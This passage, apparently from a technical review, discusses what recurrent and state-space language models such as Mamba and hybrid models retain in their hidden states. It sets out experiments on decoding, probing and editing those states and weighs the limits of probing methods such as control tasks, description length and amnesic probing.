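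Lack of space can't explain the drop at 256 tokens. Storing 256 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes at most 4,000 bits. The recurrent states of the 130M model's 24 layers contain about 590,000 numbers, so one usable bit in every 147 numbers would be enough.

In 256-token passages of news text, the decoders omitted numbers and organisation names more often than any other category. The decoder for the 130M model omitted 50.8% of numbers and 35.8% of organisation names, while the decoder for the 1.4B model omitted 22.7% and 12.3%. The larger model has a state more than five times as big, but its decoder is also about ten times as big, so the improvement may come from either. The 790M model scored higher than the 1.4B model at two passage lengths despite its smaller state, which suggests that decoder quality matters too.

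Overlap was also lower for other kinds of text. At 256 tokens, the 130M model's overlap was 41.6 on mathematics problems, compared with 69.7 on web pages. It was 59.7 on tweets in African American Vernacular English and 65.3 on versions of the same tweets in Standard American English. At four tokens, the overlaps for the two dialects were almost equal.

The study leaves it unclear whether old tokens are harder to recover than new ones. According to its text, the decoder omitted tokens at the start of a passage up to six times as often as those at the end, but according to the caption of the accompanying plot, it made more errors at later positions. Both might be true if they refer to different measures. A decoder that writes from left to right bases each token partly on what it has already written, including mistakes, so errors can accumulate towards the end even if the state retains the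 end best.

### Rare words or unpredictable words?

Hossain and colleagues suggest that Mamba forgets numbers partly because each one is rare in its training data. In a sample of that data, each distinct number occurred 14 times on average, compared with 30 times for each noun and about 16,000 times for each determiner, such as "the". Determiners also had the lowest omission rate.

But rarity doesn't explain some of the omissions well. The most frequently omitted tokens include " 4", " 1", "with" and "and", which are all common. For the 1.4B model, punctuation had one of the highest omission rates after numbers, although each distinct mark occurred 584 times on average. "Suppose" and "List" are also among the most omitted. These words often open questions in the mathematics collection, so the decoder may be reconstructing whole passages of mathematics poorly, not only their numbers.

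Predictability may be a better explanation. A reader can often guess a missing "the" from the words around it, but not a missing "42". Hossain and colleagues found higher omission rates in passages that the model predicted less well, as measured by perplexity.

The decoder is itself a language model, so it can also exploit predictability. The omission rate compares how often a token occurs in the original and in the reconstruction, regardless of position. A decoder that ignored the state and wrote typical news text would produce about as many "the"s as the original, but almost none of the original's numbers. Its omission rate would therefore be much higher for numbers than for determiners, even though it had recovered nothing from the state.

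Hossain and colleagues' test with random numbers removes this advantage, because the decoder can't guess the next number in a random sequence. At 256 tokens, the 130M model's score fell to 0.5, compared with 66.5 for ordinary text. This shows how much the decoder relies on the patterns of ordinary text, but the lower score doesn't cleanly measure what the state holds either. The convolution buffers alone hold the last four numbers, and reproducing them would score about 1.6 points, counting token by token. The decoder, which had been trained only on ordinary text, evidently failed to use this information.

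Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that decoder errors may account for some omissions, but argue that these errors don't overturn the main findings, since the method reproduces known effects of passage length and model size. A stricter control would also run the decoder with the state from a different passage. The change in omission rate for each kind of word would show how much the state contributes to recovering it. Without that control, the safest conclusion is that numbers are hard to recover from the state and context together. It is still uncertain how much less the state itself keeps of numbers than of other words.

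### A phonebook with the question first

*Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) used a task that, unlike news text, clearly separates relevant from irrelevant words. The model first reads whose phone number it will have to give, then reads a list of names and ten-digit numbers, and finally has to produce the requested number. Because the question comes first, all the other entries are irrelevant as soon as the model reads them. If the question came last, every entry would be relevant until then. To solve the task perfectly, a model has to remember the name until it finds the matching entry, and after that only the phone number, which takes about 33 bits. Each layer's state in these models has more than a million values.

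Yarden and colleagues tested two Mamba-2 models, Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter model and Mamba-Codestral, on phonebook lookup. Accuracy fell as the phonebook grew. Putting the word "target" before the requested entry more than doubled the Nvidia model's accuracy on long phonebooks, even though a careful reader would learn nothing from this flag. Accuracy still fell with length, but much less.

The model could have stored the number and then failed to retrieve it. To check this, Yarden and colleagues replaced the phone numbers with 20 single-token professions and trained a linear probe for each layer to predict the target's profession from the state. They used states from points after the target entry, kept each prompt's states in a single set, and standardised each component of the state. Without the flag, the probes were less accurate and the profession became readable only in later layers,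 so the model had stored the target less well to begin with.

The gates showed the same pattern. With the flag, the model gave the target's digits clearly larger gate values than the digits of other entries, and did so from earlier layers onward. Two interventions tested whether this difference matters:

- **Patching.** Yarden and colleagues ran the same phonebook with and without the flag and copied the gate values for the target's ten digits from one run to the other. With the flagged run's gates, accuracy on the unflagged phonebook rose to nearly the flagged level. Copying in the other direction lowered flagged accuracy to the unflagged level.
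- **Scaling.** They multiplied the gates for the same ten digits by a constant. Larger gates brought accuracy close to 100%, and smaller ones brought it close to zero.

The state can therefore hold the number, and the rest of the model can retrieve it. The model fails because its gates don't open wide enough at the right ten tokens. Scaling the gates at those tokens is not a practical remedy because it requires knowing in advance where the answer is.

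### Why do the gates open too late?

The gate for a digit can respond to the digit's relevance only if the digit's vector already encodes it. A layer must first compare the name in the current entry with the name in the question. The result must then reach the digits that follow the name, and only gates in layers above that point can use it. The flag shortens this process because the word "target" comes just before the entry.

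Yarden and colleagues trained linear probes to tell the last digit of the target entry from the last digits of other entries. With the flag, the probes could read relevance after one or two layers. Without it, their accuracy levelled off only after nearly 10 of the Nvidia model's 56 layers. Probes on the gate values improved later still, gaining accuracy gradually over about 10 layers, starting near the layer where relevance first became readable in the digit's vector.

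To find out which layers matter, Yarden and colleagues repeated the patching experiment on the first layer, then the first two, and so on. Most of the gain came from the early and middle layers. In some of these layers, the model made important updates to its state even though its gates did not yet distinguish the target from the rest of the input.

The probes had only about 400 target entries to learn from, and each vector has 4,096 numbers, so relevance might be present somewhat earlier in a form that needs more data to find. But if so, the delay in the gates would be longer.

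The late arrival of the relevance signal explains only part of the failure. Yarden and colleagues report that the linear probe could read relevance perfectly from the digit vectors throughout the critical layers, but the gates in the earlier critical layers still failed to reflect it. Each gate applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the same vector the probe reads, so different weights could have opened it on the same signal. The problem in these layers therefore seems to be how the gates were trained, and a missing signal can be the cause only in the layers below them. Ordinary text may not train gates to respond to relevance in this way if nearby words usually reveal which tokens matter. Yarden and colleagues mention two possible causes, a mismatch with training and a design that computes each gate from one token's vector alone.

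### Reading the state without training a probe

Both studies so far trained a model to extract information from the state. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, used the language model's own later computation instead. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from the question of how a small change in the state would alter the model's final vectors, from which it predicts the next tokens:

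```
J = average over texts and positions of  ∂Z/∂s_t
```

Here s_t is the state of one layer, and Z is the sum of the model's final-layer vectors at the current and later positions. Wang and Reid averaged this derivative over 1,000 Wikipedia texts. To read a new state, they multiply it by J and pass the result through the model's output layer, which ranks the whole vocabulary. The state tends to make the model output the words ranked highest. The method uses no labels, so it can't learn a task as a trained probe can, but it may miss information that affects the output in other ways.

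They tested it on six kinds of prompt, each requiring an unstated concept on the way to the answer. For example, a model that completes a sentence about the northern border of the state with the Space Needle may first work out that the tower is in Seattle. The score is 1 if the lens always ranks the concept first in at least one layer, and 0 if it never ranks it in the top 100. For Mamba-2, Wang and Reid compared the state with the residual stream, the vector that each layer passes up to the next for a single token:

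| Task | Residual stream | Recurrent state | State with its entries shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in two steps | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.021 |
| Translation between languages | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.056 |
| Order of arithmetic operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.164 |
| Rhymes in poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.049 |
| Word association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.022 |
| Correcting typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.040 |

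The state was ahead on all six tasks. In Mamba-1 and the two versions of Mamba-3, it was ahead on four or five.

The state can also hold a concept while the residual stream shows no sign of it. In one layer of Mamba-2, "Seattle" ranked first in the state from the end of "Needle" to the last word of the prompt. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model read "its northern border", then returned at the end. But in a question about emeralds, the birthstone for May, "May" never entered the state's top 100, although it appeared late in the residual stream and the model answered correctly.

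### How many words of a list stay readable?

Wang and Reid also gave the models lists of 80 words and counted how many words already read were among the lens's top five in at least one layer. These are averages over the last quarter of the list:

| Model | Layers read | Words readable |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 63 | 7.5 |
| Mamba-2 | 63 | 6.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 23 | 3.1 |
| Mamba-3 | 23 | 5.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5, a hybrid | 23 | 3.1 |
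| Pythia, a transformer | 31, residual stream only | 2.1 |

The count rises with the number of layers read, so the apparent decline from Mamba-1 to Mamba-3 means little. When Wang and Reid read 23 layers in each, Mamba-3 had a much higher count than Mamba-2. The comparison with Pythia also makes recurrence look better than it should, because the lens didn't read the KV cache, where a transformer stores information about earlier tokens.

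Some of the readable words may be guesses. One list had 20 countries, 20 first names, 20 surnames and 20 cities. A model reading cities will predict more cities, and some of those will already have appeared. Running the same count on equally common cities that were not on the list would show how many hits to expect without memory.

For that list, Mamba-3's count of readable words was 6 after 20 words and 9 after all 80, so the readable share fell from 30% to 11%. Wang and Reid saved only the counts and not the words, so we can't tell whether the lost words were the oldest, the least typical of their category, or a random selection.

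### Naming a concept and reasoning with it

The lens gives each word a direction in the state, which makes it possible to edit the state as well as read it. If a is the direction for the current concept and b the direction for a new one, both of length 1, Wang and Reid change the state to

```
s + |s · a| (b − a)
```

In the simpler test, the model is about to name a country, say Canada, and the edit replaces Canada with Brazil. It succeeds if "Brazil" enters the model's five most likely next tokens. The harder test requires an inference. If the edit replaces Einstein with Newton in a question about the physicist's first name, the model should answer "Isaac". Editing only the recurrent state gave these results:

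| Model | Names the new concept | Gives the answer that follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 290 of 446 (65%) | 1 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 258 of 335 (77%) | 2 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | 662 of 728 (91%) | 16 of 90 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 489 of 621 (79%) | 5 of 90 |

Random edits of the same size almost never made Mamba-1, Mamba-2 or Mamba-3 output the new concept, and did so in at most 17 of 621 trials with Nemotron. An older method, which swaps the amounts of a and b in the state, worked in at most 7% of trials.

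When Wang and Reid edited the state and the residual stream together, Mamba-3 gave the correct inference in none of 90 cases and output the new concept itself in 74. When prompted for the first name, for example, it output "Newton". A strong edit seems to push the word directly into the output instead of changing the concept the model uses in its inference.

The gap between naming an edited-in concept and drawing inferences from it also appears in Pythia, a transformer. Edits to its residual stream made it name the new concept in 298 of 399 trials but give the right inference in only 2 of 90. Without any edit, Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 answered only 20 to 27 of the 90 inference questions correctly, so even a perfect edit could not have produced many correct inferences.

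### Rarity, late recognition and age

A phone number deep in a long list is unpredictable, hard to recognise as relevant, and old by the time the model needs it. Any of these could explain its loss, but the experiments partly separate them. Hossain and colleagues compared numbers and determiners in passages of the same length, so age is unlikely to explain the difference between them. In Yarden and colleagues' probing experiment, the professions were ordinary words that occurred equally often, and the model still stored the target profession less well when it wasn't flagged. Late recognition can therefore cause losses even when the target isn't rare. Accuracy on flagged phonebooks still fell with length, which suggests that age, or the amount of text in between, matters even when the model recognises the target at once.

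Late recognition and age also make each other worse, as the trace formula shows. Suppose the target is in the middle of a 150-entry phonebook, with about 16 tokens per entry. Some 1,200 tokens follow it. If the gate can't tell the target from the rest, it has to give every token the same Δ. With a = 1, and ignoring B and x, the target's final trace is

```
Δ · e^(−1200 Δ)
```

A large Δ writes the target strongly but then erases it, while a small Δ hardly writes it. The best fixed value is Δ = 1/1200, which leaves a trace of about 0.0003. A gate that detected the target could use Δ = 1 for it and almost 0 for everything afterwards, leaving a trace about 3,000 times as strong. Real layers have many entries with different decay rates, but the same trade-off applies to each.

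A predictable word can be recovered from only a weak trace in the hidden state, because a decoder or the model's own later layers can fill in the rest. The state has to store a random digit in full, because it can't be predicted.

A single phonebook experiment could vary all three by changing the distance to the target, adding or removing the flag, and using either digits or words that the context makes likely. The formula also predicts that the target's effective age is the sum of the gate values since it appeared, so a hundred tokens with nearly closed gates should erase less of it than ten with open gates.

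### What does the state keep when attention is available?

A hybrid model can look up a phone number in the KV cache, so training does less to make the recurrent state keep it. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested the two kinds of memory separately in Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1. They deleted either the KV cache or the recurrent state after the model had read a context and before it read the question.

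With only the KV cache, the models kept 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy at looking up a value in a small dictionary or an item in a list. With only the recurrent state, their accuracy was zero, even for very short lists. The pattern was reversed for instructions about style. After a context such as "Answer only in French", the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy at choosing the language with only the state, and about 1% with only the cache. With only the cache, they could still name the language they were supposed to use, but they answered in English.

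Deleting one memory puts the model in a condition that did not occur in training, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer contained the value from the first context and was in the language of the second.

The state did keep some information about individual words. After a list containing "bed", "pillow" and "dream", models with only the recurrent state often wrongly identified "sleep" as a listed word. After a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight", they often made the same mistake with "sunlight". They rarely made it with unrelated words, or with compounds that had only one part on the list. The state seems to preserve meanings and parts of words, but not which parts belonged together.

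Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that the recurrent layers of a hybrid model contribute to retrieval, contrary to the stronger hypothesis in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) that they contribute nothing. Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and a question about one of them. They then replaced the output of one block of recurrent layers at the last token with the output from a prompt with a question about a different word. The model answered that other question in 99 of 100 cases, although its own prompt had not changed. Transplanting the block's recurrent state also redirected the answer.

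The two results are consistent because the recurrent state records what to find in the text, and attention finds it. After deleting the state, Afendulev and colleagues let the model read the question normally, so it could rebuild that record and then use the cache.

This division of labour agrees with the earlier finding that training protects the information that later outputs need from the state. The dictionary's values still matter to the task, but the state no longer has to supply them. Afendulev and colleagues point out that purely recurrent models do achieve some recall on such tasks. But the hybrids' zero scores measure only what they could answer, and the researchers trained no probes. Training a probe to decode the values from Qwen3.5's recurrent state would show whether they are missing or present but unused.

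## What does a probe prove about what the network computes?

If a probe found the dictionary's values in Qwen3.5's recurrent state, the model might never use that copy. A probe's score measures only how well the probe predicts a label, though researchers often infer more from it. A high score doesn't prove that the network uses an input, represents it in a simple form or remembers it, nor does a low score prove that the input is gone.

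### Does a network use what a probe can read?

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks keep properties that they don't need. Their networks had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless for this task, they kept only sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They made two more training sets in the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally many ordinary pairs. A probe then predicted each property from the networks' vectors for new sentences, in which the property did vary. With the last state of a bidirectional LSTM as the sentence vector, the probe's accuracies were:

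| Property | Network trained on ordinary pairs | Network trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 80.4% | 78.4% |
| Number of the subject | 81.5% | 78.9% |
| Number of the object | 72.7% | 72.8% |

Chance accuracy is 50%. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the word vectors started from random values instead, accuracy for tense fell to about 63% in both columns.

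A network trained only on past-tense sentences has no chance to learn to ignore tense, so this experiment is a weak test of whether networks discard useless inputs. Ravichander and colleagues therefore added an artificial task in which the useless input does vary. A network reads two strings of a's and b's, up to 30 letters long, and decides whether they begin with the same letter. A random half of the strings also contain a c somewhere after the first letter, but the c doesn't affect the answer. A bidirectional LSTM with 200 units learned the task perfectly, yet a probe trained on its final state was 90.3% accurate at detecting whether a string contained a c, compared with 50.2% for always giving the most common answer.

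The c is irrelevant as soon as the network reads it, but information about it doesn't fade as information about closed brackets did in Sennhauser and Berwick's network. A likely reason is that the network has spare capacity. The task requires it to keep only one letter from each string, and smaller networks kept less information about the c but were just as accurate. Detecting whether a c has appeared is also easier than identifying the input at a fixed lag, because a single lasting signal that a c appeared would be enough.

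The probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how useful the c was. When the program inserted a c into every string that began with a, the c was a partial clue to the answer, but the probe's accuracy was 91.1%, hardly higher than for the random c. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes information that can be decoded but isn't used as "leftover" from earlier processing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example from vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but changing those vectors no longer affected the prediction.

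### Does the probe do the computing?

A probe can also succeed by computing the answer itself. Suppose a network is a delay line of 20 units, which start at zero and store +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. For strings of up to 20 symbols, the nesting depth is the sum of the units, so a linear probe can predict it perfectly even though the network only copies symbols and never adds them up.

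Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random part-of-speech tag and keeps it in every sentence. The network can't have learned these tags, so the probe must memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from two bidirectional LSTM layers:

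| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gains only 0.1 points on the real tags, and it can memorise nearly all the random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes, didn't make it more selective.

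Selectivity can also reveal differences between networks that accuracy barely shows. On the real tags, a linear probe did slightly worse on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, and barely better than on an untrained LSTM (96.3%). But its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained LSTM. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe relies less on recognising individual words on the second layer.

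A problem with the measure is that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. To look up a word's random tag, the probe must first identify the word from the state. In the same figures, the linear probe's accuracy on random tags was 75.7% for the untrained LSTM, 71.2% for ELMo's first layer and 65.2% for its second. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a larger effect in the transformer GPT-2. With the trained model, a multilayer probe scored 69.6% on random tags and had a selectivity of 24.4. With random weights, a probe of the same design scored 45.7% and had a selectivity of 2.2.

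Selectivity is useful for choosing between probes on the same states, but it is a poor way to compare networks or lags because symbols may be easier to identify in some states than in others.

### Information and effort

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue against limiting the probe's complexity. If the aim is to estimate the mutual information between a state and a label, every probe gives a lower bound, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest one. They therefore see no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation containing the answer.

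Their argument implies that if every context leads to a different vector, the vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. The same holds for a recurrent network that reaches a different state for every input sequence, such as the single unit described earlier. That unit's state contains the type of every past bracket, so a rise in error with lag would measure only how hard the types are to extract. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers need a precise definition of ease of extraction.

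Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer one. Suppose two people both have the states, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. They divide the n labels into blocks. The sender transmits the first block, of n₁ labels with K possible values each, without any model. Both then train the same probe on everything sent so far and use it to encode the next block:

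```
code length = n₁ log2 K − Σ log2 p(label | state, probe trained on earlier blocks)
```

The sum covers all labels after the first block. The code is short if the probe becomes accurate after few examples and long if it has to memorise the labels. On ELMo's first layer, a large probe reached 97.5% accuracy on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The code lengths differed much more. For about 950,000 words, the code took 96,000 bits for the real tags and 515,000 for the random ones, or 0.10 and 0.54 bits per word. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the code for the random tags was 1.7 times as long.

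Code length accounts for the amount of probe training data, which Zhang and Bowman found can determine how well an untrained LSTM compares with a trained one. In a memory study, it could distinguish between a bracket that a probe can read after a hundred examples and one that takes twenty thousand. But the network's own output layer may not use the information that a probe can easily extract.

### A control task for brackets

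Hewitt and Liang's control works for English because a probe has to memorise tags for thousands of words. The bracket language has only four symbols, which even a small probe can memorise, and two labels can be assigned to them in only 16 ways. Two of these labellings are the real task, bracket type, and the same task with the labels swapped. Open brackets use only two symbols, so they have four labellings. Two give both symbols the same label, and the other two are again the real task and its swapped version. The control accuracy would therefore mostly measure whether the probe can read the symbol, which the main probe already measures.

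A better control would give each run of six symbols a random label, "square" or "curly", and label every state by the six symbols read most recently. Valid bracket strings contain 1,720 different runs of six symbols, so each run occurs about 12 times on average in 20,000 training states. A probe can therefore learn many of the labels, but only by combining several past symbols in an arbitrary way. Labeling complete histories instead wouldn't work, because they hardly ever repeat and every probe would score 50% on fresh strings.

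Suppose a multilayer probe recovers the bracket at lag 5 better than a linear probe does. If it is no better on the random labels, its advantage probably comes from how the state stores the bracket. If it is also much better on the random labels, the probe may be computing part of the answer itself. Both probes must read the same states, because a state that has lost some of the six symbols lowers any probe's score on the random labels.

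### When does a low score mean the input is gone?

A probe that performs at chance may be too simple, trained on too few examples or reading from the wrong place. In Stroud and colleagues' networks, for example, the colour signal lay below the firing threshold, where a probe of firing rates can miss it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that decodability is a matter of degree, because decoding the same information can require very different amounts of data or very different decoders.

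A probe can fail to detect information that the network still encodes. Ravichander and colleagues trained a network on the a-and-b strings alongside an adversary, a probe trained to detect the c, and also trained the network to make the adversary fail. In one run, the adversary's accuracy ended at 49.4%, no better than chance, but a new probe on the finished network detected the c with 94.5% accuracy. They tried six strengths of this adversarial training on the random c, and a new probe scored at least 94.5% every time.

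Information that affects the output can also be hard to decode. In the middle layers of the counting transformers, probes recovered little about the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, yet changing those vectors flipped the prediction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* points out that the vectors might carry an intermediate signal rather than the count itself.

A wrong answer from the network doesn't prove that the information is missing either. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal example. Let Z be the correct answer, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and suppose the state holds Z exactly. The network computes these scores and chooses the answer with the higher one:

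| Correct answer Z | Score for answer 0 | Score for answer 1 | Network's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The network is right only half the time, but the score for answer 1 still reveals Z perfectly.

With an artificial language, researchers can look for a trace without training a probe. They can run the frozen network on two strings that differ only in the type of one closed pair and compare the states afterwards. Any difference between the states, however small, is a trace of the type. If the states are exactly the same for every such pair of strings, no probe could recover it. To claim that a trace is unreadable in practice, researchers need a probe whose accuracy has stopped improving with more data, and evidence that this probe can detect weak signals. They could test this by adding a signal of known size to the states and checking that the probe detects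 it.

### Does a readable symbol mean the network remembers it?

A probe can infer a symbol that is no longer in the state from those still in the state. Suppose a network's state contains only the newest symbol, a closing curly bracket. The previous symbol was either the matching opening bracket, which must be curly, or the closing bracket of an inner pair, which can be either type. If the two cases are equally common, and so are the two types of inner pair, a probe that always predicts "curly" is right 75% of the time at lag 1.

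A probe may rely on features that merely correlate with the property it is meant to detect, even when it doesn't need them. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove this for linear probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. Suppose one number in the state gives a bracket's type as +1 or −1, and another number happens to agree with it on the examples nearest the boundary. The first number alone gives a margin of 1, but using both can give a margin of √2, so the probe puts weight on both.

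To correct for inference, one can compare two predictors of the symbol. The first sees all the other symbols read so far, and the second also sees the state:

```
memory beyond inference = H(x_{t-k} | other symbols) − H(x_{t-k} | other symbols, h_t)
```

This adapts what Pimentel and colleagues call gain, the information a representation adds to a simpler baseline. In their English data, the uncertainty about the grammatical relation between two words was 4.48 bits. Word vectors that stay the same in every sentence reduced this to 1.00 bit, while vectors from the language model BERT reduced it to 0.45. The gain from context was therefore only 0.55 bits, or about 12% of the original uncertainty.

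An open bracket's type can't be inferred from the other symbols, so any information the state adds about it is memory. A closed bracket's type can always be inferred from its partner, so the measure is zero. The pair must then count as one item, and the question is whether the state still holds the pair's type.

English text has many partial clues and no such simple solution. A practical test is to replace a letter with one that doesn't fit, such as the q of "queen" with a z, and run the frozen network again. If the probe still predicts "q", it was inferring the letter from the letters that follow.

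### Correcting a state to correct an answer

Giulianelli and colleagues had tracked whether a verb's subject was singular or plural in the state of an LSTM language model. To test whether the model uses this information, they changed that state. They took their agreement test from Gulordava and colleagues. It has 41 natural sentences with at least three words between subject and verb, and nine nonsense versions of each, in which random words of the same grammatical kind replace the originals. The model passes if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

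The probes had already shown where errors begin. Probes on the second layer's cell vector were 91% accurate on sentences where the model chose the right verb form, but only 65% accurate where it chose the wrong one. The separate probes for each step also did worse on the sentences the model got wrong, even at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared. After a noun of the opposite number, their accuracy fell below chance, which means they were still detecting something, probably the number of that noun.

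Giulianelli and colleagues therefore intervened just after the subject. Four probes, one each for h and c in both layers, predicted the number. The researchers calculated how far each prediction was from the correct label and moved the state a small step in the direction that reduced this error:

```
s ← s − 0.5 · ∂(probe error)/∂s
```

The LSTM then read the rest of the sentence as usual. In the example "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", it had slightly preferred "suggest" to "suggests". After the correction it clearly preferred "suggests", while its scores for the other words hardly changed. The effect of the correction lasted for several steps and also appeared in the gates, which the researchers had not edited. Overall accuracy rose:

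| Sentences | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| Nonsense | 70.7% | 75.6% |

The percentages in the first row are based on 41 sentences, so the gain is three sentences. The second row is stronger evidence because it covers 369 sentences, and the model got 18 more of them right.

The result shows that the probes found directions in the state that influence the verb several words later. But the researchers used the correct label to calculate each change, so they may have supplied information that the LSTM lacked. The LSTM can use number information in this form, but it is unclear how much it relied on these directions before the edit. Researchers could also test the effect of pushing the state towards the wrong number, which should cause errors in sentences the LSTM previously got right, and of making random changes of the same size, which should have little effect.

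### Removing information

Amnesic probing tests use by deleting information instead of correcting it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if a model uses a property, removing it should damage the model's predictions. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe and then deletes the component of every vector that the probe reads. For a probe with a single direction w of length 1, this is

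```
h ← h − (h · w) w
```

The method then trains another linear probe on what is left and repeats the deletion until no probe does noticeably better than always giving the most common answer. As a control, Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions. They applied the method to BERT's vectors just before it predicts words:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Word prediction, original | Property removed | Random directions removed |
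|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe can easily decode where a phrase starts from BERT's representations, but removing that information didn't lower BERT's accuracy at predicting a word it could see. When the word was masked, as in BERT's training, removing the same information lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. So a network can make slight use of a property in one setting and none in another.

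A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers that could not have used a given property, because it never varied in their training data. Removing the property with INLP should not have affected their accuracy, but whenever the property and the correct answer were correlated in the data used for removal, enough rounds of INLP reduced a sentence-pair classifier's accuracy to chance. The probes had partly relied on features correlated with the property, so INLP removed those too. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used the property. Eliminating the correlation prevented this drop for sentence pairs, but in a simpler artificial task, repeated removal still eventually destroyed the useful features.

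Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the BERT experiment and compared INLP with gentler methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, which runs from the average of all the other classes to the average of that class. These are the resulting accuracies in word prediction, which was 94.1% before any removal:

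| Property | Method | Directions | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |

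BERT's vectors have only 768 entries, so INLP destroyed nearly everything for the first two properties, and random deletion did even more damage. Mean projection passed the random control every time. LEACE, a third method that provably removes all linear information about a property, gave similar results.

The size of the damage still depends heavily on the method. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 85 points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, although after each method a linear probe scored about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Deleting random directions is also a lenient control for the gentler methods, because the differences between class averages probably lie along directions in which the vectors vary a lot. Deleting any such direction could do more harm than deleting a random one. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the correct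 labels back to the damaged model and retrained its last part. Accuracy recovered to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, which suggests that these methods had deleted little else the model needed.

### Replacing one value with another

Deletion puts a network in a state that it may never enter in normal use. An alternative is to change a property to another of its possible values, for example from singular to plural. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared both approaches on subject-verb agreement in BERT. They trained separate probes to check each edit. Completeness, C, measures how fully the edit changed the intended property, and selectivity, S, measures how well it preserved another one. (This differs from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.) They combine the two into a single score:

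```
reliability = 2CS / (C + S)
```

An edit that does nothing has S = 1 and C = 0, so its reliability is zero. Replacing a value was far more reliable than removing it, and the more reliable methods changed the model's behaviour more. No method was reliable in every layer. The checks are also probes, so an edit that looks complete may still leave information that the checking probe can't detect.

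Recurrent networks are well suited to such tests. If researchers edit h and c in every layer, the network can't read the original symbol again, whereas a transformer can often recover it from other positions. In the 20-unit bracket network, researchers could run the network on two strings that differ only in the type of one open bracket, stop both runs after the same step, and swap only the part of the state that the probe reads. If the network uses that part, its prediction should flip when that bracket closes and stay the same for all other brackets. Swapping the whole state would show the largest possible effect, and random swaps of the same size would show the effect of disturbance alone.

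The same exchange for a closed pair should not change any later prediction. If it does, a leftover trace is interfering with the network's answers, and the output depends on an input that is irrelevant to the task. So we can't tell whether the network uses an input from its relevance to the task, or from whether a probe can read it from the hidden state.

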